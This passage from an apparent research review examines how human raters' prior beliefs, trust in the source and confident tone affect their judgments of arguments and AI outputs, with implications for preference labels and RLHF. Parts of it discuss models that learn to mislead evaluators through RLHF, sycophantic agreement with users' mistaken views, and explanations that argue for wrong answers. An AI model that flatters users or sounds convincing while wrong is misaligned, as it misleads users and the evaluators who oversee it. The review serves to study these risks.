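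Some of the bad arguments in the third experiment were inconsistent, meaning they mixed evidence for and against their conclusion. On each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order but ended in opposite conclusions. Participants on each side gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics. Differences in the quality of the evidence can hardly explain this.

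Two related studies show in more detail how much ratings varied with belief and argument quality. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, analysed ratings from 152 Americans. Each argument was 75 words long and was either good, inconsistent or based on an authority figure's endorsement. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, tested 112 people with good and inconsistent arguments only. Both studies used a seven-point scale for belief and a six-point scale for argument quality. The last column shows how many steps on the belief scale would change a rating as much as the difference in quality did.

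| Comparison | Effect of quality | Effect of belief, end to end | Equivalent steps of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, good against authority-based | 1.45 points | 1.95 points | 4.5 |
| 2024 study, good against inconsistent | 0.79 points | 1.95 points | 2.4 |
| 2025 study, good against inconsistent | 0.68 points | 1.2 points | 3.4 |

The finding that belief matters more than quality depends on how the two are compared. The belief effect is the difference in ratings between people at opposite ends of the belief scale, "extremely false" and "extremely true", and it is larger than the quality effect in every row of the table. Two people one step apart on that scale would differ by only about a fifth to a third of a point, which is much less than the quality effect. The size of the quality effect also depends on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments.

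Neither study found that belief mattered more for some kinds of argument than for others. People rated an argument higher when they agreed with it, by about the same amount whether it was good or bad. In the 2024 study, a strong believer would on average rate an inconsistent argument for their own view above a good argument against it.

The inconsistent arguments are relevant to AI outputs because a long answer can easily include a point that undermines its own conclusion. Participants marked down the inconsistent arguments, but less than the appeals to authority. Deans-Browne and colleagues suspect that readers overlook a contradiction when the evidence around it is strong.

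The memory study tested one explanation for the belief effect. An argument people agree with might remind them of other points in its favour, which they then credit to the argument. If so, they should later remember supporting statements that the argument never contained. The researchers gave participants a surprise recognition test and found no general effect of this kind. They did find a small effect for the inconsistent arguments, about a quarter of a point on a six-point confidence scale.

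The pattern also appears outside American politics. In two experiments with 840 British adults, *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne et al., 2026) found that people rated arguments about immigrants as stronger when the arguments matched their own view, whether favourable or opposed.

### Whether reasoning skill protects

In their third experiment, Wolfe and Kurby tested whether good reasoners are less biased, which would let a company reduce the bias by hiring them. They gave the students 18 verbal reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. Students with higher scores were better at telling acceptable arguments from flawed ones, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.29. But scores were unrelated to the criterion (how readily students called an argument acceptable), and belief shifted the criterion about as much for good reasoners as for poor ones.

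Higher sensitivity may offer some protection against the influence of belief. In both the second and third experiments, students with higher sensitivity were less swayed by belief when they judged arguments in favour of spanking. This pattern didn't appear for arguments against spanking or for either set of arguments about television. The participants were all students at one university, so the results provide little evidence about specialists with much more training.

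An older study, Stanovich and West (1997), had a more hopeful result. As Wolfe and Kurby describe it, people rated arguments on 23 topics, and those whose ratings followed experts' ratings more closely were less influenced by their own beliefs. Some of this relationship probably comes from the method, because ratings that shift with a person's beliefs will follow the experts' less closely. Wolfe and Kurby's test is less exposed to this problem because the criterion and d′ are separate measures. Stanovich and Toplak's earlier finding that open-minded thinkers show no less myside bias is also evidence against a protective effect.

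Some researchers claim the opposite, that skill makes the bias worse. Gampa and colleagues cite Kahan, Peters and others (2017), who reported that people with better quantitative skills can use them to interpret data selectively in favour of their political outlook. This idea, known as motivated numeracy, would be a problem for anyone recruiting expert raters, but it is not settled, and it concerns numerical data rather than the logic of an argument. In Wolfe and Kurby's work, the better reasoners were no more biased than the others.

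Skilled raters will probably catch more bad arguments overall but still lean towards their own side. Screening with syllogisms may not identify the raters who don't. Wolfe and Kurby cite work by Thompson and Evans (2012) in which people's belief bias on formal arguments didn't predict their bias on informal ones.

### The case for using prior belief

Some researchers think that much of the influence of belief, which this section has so far treated as an error, is reasonable. According to Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, Hahn and Oaksford's 2007 Bayesian model of argument evaluation implies that prior beliefs should have a sizeable effect on how good an argument seems, alongside the argument's quality and type.

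Readers can't check everything in an argument. Its statistics may be wrong or selectively chosen, and a long inference may hide a mistake. A sound argument never has a false conclusion, so if the conclusion is probably false, the argument probably has a flaw, even if the reader can't find it. Most people would judge a proof that 1 equals 2 this way.

How likely a rater should think an argument is to be sound can depend heavily on how likely they already think its conclusion is to be true. Arguments for false conclusions are never sound, but suppose that 80% of the arguments people offer for true conclusions are. A rater who thinks a conclusion is 90% likely to be true should expect an argument for it to be sound with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A rater who thinks the same conclusion is only 10% likely to be true should expect this with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

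Both raters now read the argument carefully and find no fault. Suppose that such a reading passes 90% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the argument is sound:

First rater: (0.72 × 0.9) / (0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.3) ≈ 0.89

Second rater: (0.08 × 0.9) / (0.08 × 0.9 + 0.92 × 0.3) ≈ 0.21

The two raters read the same text with equal care and reasoned correctly, but one is fairly confident in the argument and the other thinks it is probably unsound. An observer who saw only their ratings would call this myside bias. The same applies to judgments of argument strength, where a supporter of gun rights who reads an alarming comparison of murder rates may reasonably suspect that someone has picked the countries to make a point.

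This defence is limited, even for argument strength. Suppose two readers trust the evidence and agree that it is three times as likely to turn up if the conclusion is true as if it is false. A reader who started at 20% should move to about 43%, and one who started at 80% should move to about 92%. They still disagree about the conclusion, but they should agree on how much the evidence supports it, since it tripled the odds for both of them. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues asked participants to rate this support, so any participants who instead reported how likely the conclusion now seemed were answering a different question. Prior belief can legitimately affect that rating only through doubts about the evidence itself.

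The defence is also hard to apply to Wolfe and Kurby's flawed arguments. For example, children's comments during a television show are not evidence that the show makes them violent, whatever the reader believes about television.

Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues think the belief effect is probably a mixture. Some of it may be rational updating, and some may come from people replacing a hard question (is this a good argument?) with an easier one (do I believe this?). It is unclear how large each part is. A 2026 study by Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski of how partisans judge misinformation, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, also concluded that the bias isn't only due to differences in what partisans know.

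### Why validity is different

The case changes when the question is only whether the conclusion follows. In the first study by Gampa and colleagues, half the arguments were valid, whichever side the conclusion favoured. Before reading, then, the chance that an argument was valid was 0.5 for a welcome conclusion and 0.5 for an unwelcome one. If we keep the same reading accuracy as before, a rater who finds no fault should reach:

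(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

The correct answer is 0.75 for both liberals and conservatives. The calculation does not use a rater's views on abortion or taxes, so if the two groups answer differently, at least one of them has made an error.

A defender can reply that participants didn't know about the even split. Outside the laboratory, people may find that bad reasoning goes with false conclusions more often than with true ones, and they may expect the same in the experiment. Sometimes the conclusion is evidence about validity. If a rater knows that every premise of a calculation is true and that the result is false, at least one step must be invalid.

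But this only works when the rater knows that the premises are true. Assuming they are true isn't enough, because the false conclusion may then come from a false premise, as in the argument that whales are fish. If letters replaced "whales" and "fish", the rater couldn't tell whether the conclusion was true but could still judge whether the argument was valid.

A rater who can't follow an argument's logic may still judge its validity better than chance by guessing from whether they believe the conclusion, at least in a batch where good reasoning and true conclusions go together. But a label produced this way isn't independent evidence that the reasoning holds. If a developer becomes more confident in the conclusion because of that label, the developer has mistaken the rater's opinion for a check on the logic.

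## Experiments in which people judge AI outputs

Prior belief affects how people judge arguments that other people wrote, and it is reasonable to expect the same with AI outputs. Raters may also accept a model's bad reasoning without agreeing with its conclusion, because they trust the source or because the flaw is hard to spot. In several recent experiments, people judged text that an AI system wrote or that carried an AI label. They worked alone, without the debates or guided research that other researchers have offered to help raters. These experiments provide more evidence about the effects of trust and difficulty than about the effect of prior agreement.

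### Noticing flaws in a model's reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested 800 American crowd workers. Each person saw one picture, a short description of an everyday situation, and a moral verdict on that situation with step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4. The 400 situations came from a benchmark that records what most people think of each one. Half the participants saw a verdict that matched the majority's, and half saw the opposite.

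The reasoning contained either no flaw or one planted flaw, which was an omission, a contradiction or a hallucination. For example, a picture might show a man riding off on a bicycle, with text explaining that the bicycle belongs to a neighbour who refused to lend it. An omission would leave the refusal out of the reasoning for condemning the man. In a contradiction, the refusal would appear and later be denied. A hallucination would add a detail found in neither the picture nor the text, such as a broken lock.

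Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They also rated how much they agreed with the verdict, from 1 to 7, and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments without human review.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, majority verdict | Reported an error, opposite verdict | Agreement, majority verdict | Agreement, opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
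| Clean | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 |

Part of this is due to how hard some flaws are to spot. Whatever the verdict, people reported omissions far less often than the other two flaws, probably because a missing step leaves nothing on the page to notice. Some of these misses may be reasonable, since everyday arguments often leave out obvious steps. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have considered the missing step too obvious to mention.

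A model used as an automated judge also had trouble with omissions. When given the same question as the human participants, it caught 31% of omissions, 75% of contradictions and 82% of hallucinations. A prompt that defined the three flaws raised its score on omissions to 79%, while false alarms on clean reasoning stayed at 20%. A prompt to look for missing premises raised the score to 90%, but the model then also flagged half of the clean reasoning. The study didn't test whether the same definitions would help people.

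It is harder to say how often current models make these mistakes. The judge flagged at least one flaw in 19% to 26% of explanations from GPT-5.2, depending on how the researchers worded the request. But it also flagged 20% of the explanations that people had checked and found clean, so most of the GPT-5.2 explanations it flagged could be false alarms.

### Whether agreement makes people look less closely

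Participants who agreed more with the verdict reported fewer errors (correlation −0.29). Park and colleagues suggest that people who like the answer are less likely to examine the reasoning. They describe the result as an association, and there are good reasons not to treat it as causal.

People reported their agreement after reading the reasoning, so noticing a flaw probably lowered it. They were randomly assigned to see clean or flawed reasoning, and among those who saw the majority verdict, agreement was 5.86 with clean reasoning and between 4.62 and 5.15 with flawed reasoning. At least some of the correlation therefore seems to exist because flaws caused disagreement.

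The correlation is also weak, since the two measures share only about 8% of their variation. The paper gives inconsistent correlations within each kind of verdict, −0.15 and −0.20 in a table but −0.41 and −0.23 in the text. The study also did not measure how closely participants read, so someone who reported no error may have read every step and given the model the benefit of the doubt.

The effect of the verdict is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the verdict at random. People were more likely to report an error when the verdict went against the majority, whether or not the reasoning contained one. So the verdict does affect whether people report an error.

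The rates also show whether the verdict changed people's sensitivity or their criterion. Count "no error" as accepting the argument, so that H is the share of people who accepted clean reasoning and F is the average share who accepted flawed reasoning. For majority verdicts, H is 0.96 and F is 0.54:

d′ = z(0.96) − z(0.54) = 1.75 − 0.10 ≈ 1.65

c = −½(1.75 + 0.10) ≈ −0.93

For opposite verdicts, H is 0.73 and F is 0.31:

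d′ = z(0.73) − z(0.31) = 0.61 + 0.50 ≈ 1.11

c = −½(0.61 − 0.50) ≈ −0.06

People were much more likely to accept the reasoning when they agreed with the verdict, which is the usual result with syllogisms and one-sentence arguments. There is no sign here that agreeing made them worse at telling clean reasoning from flawed. Their sensitivity (d′) was higher when they agreed, though that difference depends on very few people. Only about 4 in 100 reported an error in clean reasoning for a majority verdict, and if 10 in 100 had, d′ would be about 1.18.

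This is still an imperfect measure of belief bias because the question covered factual errors as well as logical ones, and the paper notes that some participants may have treated a verdict they disliked as an error in itself. Participants may also have been right to find fault, since an argument from an accurate description to a moral verdict most people reject probably relies on a moral premise they also reject. Like the argument that whales are fish, it may be valid but unsound. The study also used the majority's view as a proxy for each participant's. A direct test would ask participants for their view of the situation before showing them the reasoning, and record how long they spent reading it.

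Adding words such as "definitely" and "certainly" to the reasoning lowered the rate of error reports from 38.3% to 31.2% for majority verdicts and from 62.3% to 52.0% for opposite ones. Agreement barely changed, so people can become less critical of reasoning without agreeing more with its conclusion. Tentative words such as "might" made little difference.

Park and colleagues interpret this to mean that confident wording makes people notice fewer errors. But their averages for the three tones match the averages over all four kinds of reasoning, including the clean kind, so the drop may mean that people became less willing to report any error, real or not.

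### Explanations for wrong answers

Park's participants could check much of the reasoning against the picture and description in front of them, which people reading about the news usually can't do. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system told them whether the headline was true or false, and they could revise their answer.

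Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw an explanation from GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. Everyone received a mix of correct and incorrect verdicts. The researchers call the incorrect ones deceptive, although the model had no plan to deceive. They prompted GPT-3 to complete "This is TRUE because..." for false headlines and "This is FALSE because..." for true ones, then selected the better explanations.

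One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation said the organisation was launching a bus tour to publicise a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology". Even if that were true, it wouldn't follow that the organisation had announced an Abort-a-Palooza.

The paper's regression results imply these average ratings after people had seen the AI's feedback.

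| Headline and feedback | Verdict only | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, correct verdict | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False headline, incorrect verdict | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headline, correct verdict | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True headline, incorrect verdict | 2.61 | 2.36 |

After incorrect verdicts with explanations, people gave false headlines higher belief ratings than true ones. The verdict accounted for most of this effect. Compared with a correct verdict, an incorrect one without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01. Adding an explanation moved ratings another 0.25 points in the same directions. These participants seem to have relied more on the AI's answer than on its reasons.

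The researchers also measured how much people changed their own ratings. In a comparison they had not planned, explanations for incorrect verdicts changed ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points more than explanations for correct ones. The paper's text gives these two figures for true and false headlines, while a table labels them as headlines and trivia. Danry and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. But people's first ratings may already have leaned the right way, which would leave honest explanations less to change.

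People who reported more trust in the AI moved further towards its incorrect verdicts, and this was equally true with and without explanations. Participants answered the trust questions at the end of the session, so their answers may partly reflect how it had gone. Scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people question their first answer, made no reliable difference.

The paper reports that people who considered themselves knowledgeable were more susceptible to deceptive explanations for false headlines, but its regression table implies a milder effect. When shown a correct verdict with no explanation, these people believed false headlines slightly less than others did. A deceptive explanation removed about half of that difference, but didn't make them believe the headlines more than others did.

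The researchers also broke each explanation into premises and a conclusion and recorded whether the explanation, if true, would guarantee the AI's verdict. When the AI wrongly called a false headline true, people believed the headline less if the explanation was invalid. The paper gives the difference as 0.35 points, but that figure compares the effect of invalidity on deceptive explanations with its effect on honest ones. The drop for deceptive explanations alone works out to about 0.23 points, from 2.58 to 2.35. That is close to the 2.39 people reported when the AI gave an incorrect verdict without an explanation, so an invalid explanation apparently added nothing to the effect of the verdict.

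This is encouraging because people responded to the logic without being asked to, although validity made almost no difference for true headlines. But the evidence is thin, because there were only 28 deceptive explanations, or about seven for each combination of true or false headline and valid or invalid reasoning if they were evenly spread. The valid and invalid explanations were also different texts, so they may have differed in other ways. According to the text, the analysis covered only people who saw explanations, but its table lists all 11,780 ratings, which would include the bare verdicts.

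*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes the wider experiment, in which a second group rated trivia statements. The 2025 paper gives the results for 610 people in this group. An incorrect verdict raised belief in false statements by about 1.2 points, and adding an explanation made almost no difference. The trivia results need some caution, because a printed example classes as true the statement that an aircraft's black box is black. The boxes are orange, so the "deceptive" explanation was the correct one.

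Unusually, the study recorded people's beliefs before they saw the AI's feedback. It didn't test whether they overlooked invalid reasoning more often when it supported their first answer. Even that analysis would show only how much the explanation changed their belief in the headline, because nobody asked them whether the reasoning was valid.

### Labels that name the source

Danry's participants always knew the feedback came from an AI system, so the experiment can't show whether they were deferring to a machine or would have accepted a confident answer from anyone. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed people the same texts under different labels.

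In one experiment, 505 American participants read 32 comments on news articles and rated the logical accuracy of each from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation or a slippery slope. One comment argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should keep to the tradition. Four groups each saw a different label, which attributed the comments to a human, an AI, a human with AI help or an AI with human help. A fifth group saw no label. People had written all the comments with AI assistance.

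| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI help | 3.37 |
| AI with human help | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Comments without fallacies received similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84. People who saw no label therefore rated them about 1.4 points higher than fallacious comments, while people who saw either of the human-led labels rated them only about half a point higher. Results were similar for the 415 participants who correctly remembered their label.

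The experiment is a good test of trust in the source. The researchers chose fairly neutral topics, such as culture and digital rights, and screened out comments that seemed politically slanted. They didn't ask what participants already believed about each topic, but they assigned the labels at random, so prior agreement is unlikely to explain the difference between groups.

Believable conclusions generally make people more willing to accept both good and bad arguments, whereas the human labels raised ratings only for the bad ones. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people who trusted the source relied on the label and put less effort into checking the logic. Participants in the two groups with human-led labels did spend less time on the task, about 25 minutes compared with 28. If they spent all of that time on the comments, the difference is about six seconds per comment.

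Charitable reading could produce the same pattern. A reader who thinks a person wrote a comment may assume the writer had a better argument in mind and fill in what is missing. Sound comments don't need this help, so their ratings wouldn't change. The experiment can't distinguish charity from inattention. Participants were about equally confident in their ratings under all four labels, so asking raters how sure they are wouldn't identify the ones a label had misled.

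People were also more likely to accept hasty generalisations and false dilemmas than slippery slopes or appeals to majority opinion. Even experts often disagree about the fallacies in this collection of comments, so the answer key is less certain than for syllogisms.

Fallacious comments got about the same ratings when labeled as AI-written as when unlabeled, and much lower ratings than when labeled as human-written. These results give little support to the idea that people accept bad reasoning because a machine produced it. The label may matter little to raters who know that every answer comes from a model. It is more likely to bias ratings when a team compares AI answers with human ones, because raters may forgive more in the human answers unless the team hides the source.

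Three language models rated the same comments, and the labels made little difference to their ratings. Overall, the models were not better judges than people. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated sound comments 1.24 points higher than fallacious ones, compared with 0.70 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap was larger than all three among people who saw no label, and smaller than all three among people who saw a human label.

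Nahar and colleagues describe mixed results in other research on source labels. In studies of writing and news, people often rate text lower when they learn that AI was involved, and the studies they cite for this include one from 2025 by Cheong and others. In studies of decision-making, people may rely on AI advice or even prefer it, especially if they think the system is more capable than they are. This could help explain why Danry's participants followed the AI so readily. They were asking it for facts they didn't have, whereas Nahar's participants could judge the comments from the text alone.

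A label can also affect one judgment without affecting another. Gallegos and others (2026) say in their title that labelling messages as AI-generated "does not reduce their persuasive effects". This is compatible with Nahar's results, since a person can rate an argument's logic poorly and still be persuaded by it. Park and colleagues report that, in recent work by Beck and others, people's attitudes to AI were a better predictor of how well they spotted errors than their demographic characteristics were, and people who viewed AI favourably relied on it too much.

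### Training a model on raters' approval

If raters approve bad reasoning, a model trained on their approval might learn to produce more of it. Wen and colleagues (2025) reported a similar effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used a reward model to train models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After training, the models' answers convinced human evaluators more easily but were no more often correct.

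Other researchers later examined the code and found serious bugs. In the story task, the software cut each story to a short opening passage before giving it to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, the passage lacked enough information to answer the question in more than 86% of cases. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only reward the model for arguments that sounded right.

They then repeated one version of the story experiment with the full text, switched to a newer model, and had it reason before answering. The original effect disappeared, and accuracy rose to over 70%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two possible answers. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the misleading trend did not return. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result.

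Wen, the study's first author, defended not giving the reward model the story, saying that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole text either. But those judges had other help, including a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine. The critics found problems in the programming task but didn't run a corrected version, and they didn't repeat the human evaluation. They accept that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead.

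The human results still suggest that a model that has learned to sound convincing can persuade people that wrong answers are right, but they are poor evidence that ordinary training produces such a model. They also have little to do with prior agreement, because evaluators would rarely have held a view about what happened in an unfamiliar story. Evaluators presumably struggled to reject the wrong answers because checking them was difficult.

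### Prior belief and validity in the same experiment

None of these experiments measured what raters already believed and then compared how they judged valid and invalid arguments written by AI. Danry and colleagues came closest, but they measured belief in the headline as the outcome. Park and colleagues varied the verdict and the reasoning independently, but asked people for their own views only afterwards. The labelling experiment was designed to avoid topics on which people would disagree.

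An experiment on AI outputs could take most of its design from the political syllogism studies by Gampa and colleagues. Researchers would record each rater's opinion on a set of claims, preferably a few days earlier so that answering doesn't influence the ratings. Each rater would then read AI-written arguments for claims they accept and claims they reject, with valid and invalid arguments equally common in both groups. All the arguments would carry the same source label. Raters would judge only validity, and the researchers would calculate d′ and c separately for accepted and rejected claims.

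Results from studies of arguments written by people may not apply to AI outputs. AI answers tend to be longer than the arguments in those studies, and Park's results suggest that confident wording makes readers less likely to object. But readers who know that a model wrote the text seem to be less lenient than they are with a human writer.

If belief affects raters as it usually does with syllogisms, they would accept more arguments for claims they already believe, whether valid or invalid, and d′ would stay about the same. If agreement instead has the effect that the human label had in Nahar's experiment, acceptance would rise mainly for invalid arguments, and d′ would fall.

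## Preference labels and expert grading in practice

Preference labels come from ordinary rating work, where raters are not told to focus on the logic. Researchers have searched large collections of these labels for signs that raters reward agreement or a confident tone. This evidence is harder to interpret than a laboratory result because a label records which answer the rater chose, but not why or what the rater already believed.

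### Answers that match the user's view

Most of this research concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Crowd workers, acting as users, had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The team then used these features to predict the workers' choices.

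The predictions were right for 71.3% of pairs held back for testing, about the same accuracy as a large reward model trained on the same data. Other things equal, workers were more likely to choose the answer that matched the user's beliefs, and matching those beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. They were also more likely to choose the more truthful answer. Each feature's effect was small, changing the probability of a choice by at most about 6 percentage points.

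A preference for agreement may be harmless when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, recorded whether each user's claim was valid, in the everyday sense of accurate and well supported. They used a language model to judge validity and to score each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). They studied three datasets, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (a public site where users vote between two models' answers) and Community Alignment (which has annotators in five countries).

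| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. In HH-RLHF, the gap between the "more" and "less" columns was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and only 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. Chatbot Arena is a troubling exception, because its voters favoured agreement most where the grader thought the user was wrong. Its corresponding gaps were 14.2 and 23.4 points. Community Alignment showed a slight preference against agreement on invalid moral claims.

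The small gaps are uncertain because the automated grader's verdicts differed from human labels on about 8% of test items. An error rate of that size could easily produce Community Alignment's overall gap of 1.5 points, although two other automated graders gave a gap in the same direction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that raters generally like flattery. They add that when a dataset contains many valid claims, raters can favor agreement for good reasons, and a model trained on their preferences can still learn that agreement is rewarded.

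*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison. The researchers wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and had a language model rewrite answers so that the two in each pair differed mainly in sycophancy. Three people judged each pair, and the majority favoured the sycophantic version about half the time. Language models acting as judges favoured it about 75% to 85% of the time. The example rewrite praises the user's "insightful question", so a dislike of gushing may partly explain why people showed no overall preference.

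Raters do worse when the flattering answer is also persuasive. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and, for each one, showed crowd workers two answers to a user who believed it. One answer explained the mistake, and the other defended it. The defence was the one that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The workers, who could not look anything up, usually chose the truthful answer, but they did so less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those to which Claude 2 gave a higher probability of being true.

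These workers had not written the user's message, so they had no mistake of their own to defend. Some may have shared the misconception and others may have been unable to refute a well-written case for it, but their labels would be the same either way.

This ambiguity affects the whole literature on sycophancy, because agreeing with the user is different from agreeing with the rater. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes two reasons a rater might reward agreement with a mistaken user. The rater may know the user is wrong but prefer an answer that is supportive and saves the user's face. Or the rater may share the mistaken belief and choose the answer that matches it, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement. They conjecture that labels favour agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The figures from preference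 datasets show that some raters reward agreement, but not how much of this is belief bias.

### Confident tone and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether raters mistake a confident tone for correctness. They told models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers who couldn't see these instructions marked errors in the answers. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, because changing the tone might also change how many errors a model makes.

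The crowd workers missed factual errors that the researchers caught, as well as places where an answer misreported its prompt. They missed more of these problems in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. The workers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, probably because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

Tone had no significant effect on how often workers said that an answer contradicted itself, the item closest to a judgment of logic. This differs slightly from Park and colleagues' finding that words such as "definitely" made people report fewer errors, but their question combined factual and logical errors. Unlike finding a contradiction, checking a fact requires outside knowledge, and a rater who lacks that knowledge may fall back on tone.

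A rater's overall impression of an answer could still affect judgments of contradiction. In a separate test, Hosking and colleagues paired some answers with the wrong prompt. This makes an answer irrelevant, but it can't make the answer contradict itself or change whether its statements are true. Raters still marked these answers as more contradictory and less factual. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early opinion of an answer, which then affects how they judge each kind of error. Belief bias is similar in that people who dislike a conclusion find fault with the logic behind it.

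A different group of raters scored overall quality and tended to give more assertive answers higher scores (correlation 0.68). This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, because better answers may also sound more assured. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a single preference label can hide the errors a developer most wants to find.

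Later studies looked for the same tendency in reward models. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Zhou and others in which reward models gave negative scores to hedged statements. They also scored plain statements above emphatic ones, so they seem to penalize hedging rather than reward emphasis. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models scored direct answers higher whether or not they were correct, so they often ranked a wrong answer above a correct one that expressed uncertainty.

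These results are only indirect evidence about people. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that surface features such as length and jargon had an average correlation of 0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with human choices on the same material. A reward model can amplify a weak pattern in its training labels. People also don't always prefer certainty. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites work by Xu and others in which people trusted answers more when the answers expressed a medium level of uncertainty.

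### What a reward model learns from a shared belief

Suppose everyone who labels answers to a certain prompt holds the same belief. Let q stand for an answer's quality, meaning everything the raters value in it apart from agreement with that belief. Let a stand for how far the answer agrees with the belief, and β for how much weight the raters give to agreement. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

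P(A preferred to B) = σ(qA − qB + β(aA − aB))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when x is 0 and approaches 1 as x grows.

A reward model gives each answer a score r and predicts that raters will prefer A with probability σ(rA − rB). Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write p for the true probability that a rater prefers A, and d for rA − rB. With plenty of labels, the average penalty that training tries to reduce is:

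L(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))

Its slope is σ(d) − p, so the penalty is lowest where σ(d) = p. Substituting the formula for p gives:

rA − rB = (qA + βaA) − (qB + βaB)

The scores r = q + βa satisfy this for every pair. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because only differences count. The reward model has therefore learned to count agreement with the raters' belief as part of what makes an answer good.

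More labels don't remove the second term. Suppose B is better reasoned, with qA − qB = −0.5, but A reaches the conclusion that raters believe, so aA = 1 and aB = 0. If β is 0.8, raters prefer A with probability σ(0.3), or about 57%. The estimated difference in score between A and B is 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.2 after 100 labels on this pair and about 0.02 after 10,000. Since the difference in quality is −0.5, the extra labels make the developer more certain of the wrong ranking.

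The same is true of anything else that raters consistently reward. If they like a confident tone, the reward model learns that preference too, and q includes it unless the analyst adds a separate term for it.

When both answers reach the same conclusion, aA − aB is 0, so the agreement term cancels. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version for prompts in which the user is mistaken, showing that only comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user can create a reward gap between the two types of answer. Under this model, a label that compares two arguments for the same conclusion is therefore safer, provided that belief shifts raters' choices without also making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

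### From a small tilt to a large one

A slight preference among raters can have a large effect after training. If two answers are equally good, raters who care a little about agreement may choose the one that agrees with their view only 56% of the time, but an accurate reward model gives it the higher score every time. In the standard mathematical description of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of producing answer A rather than answer B by e^(t(rA − rB)), where rA and rB are the answers' reward scores and t measures how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores.

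The largest effect in Sharma and colleagues' regression, about 6 percentage points, corresponds to a β of about 0.24. Suppose a model gives two equally good answers equally often, and only one agrees with the user. With t set to 5 for illustration, training raises the agreeing answer's share from 50% to 77%.

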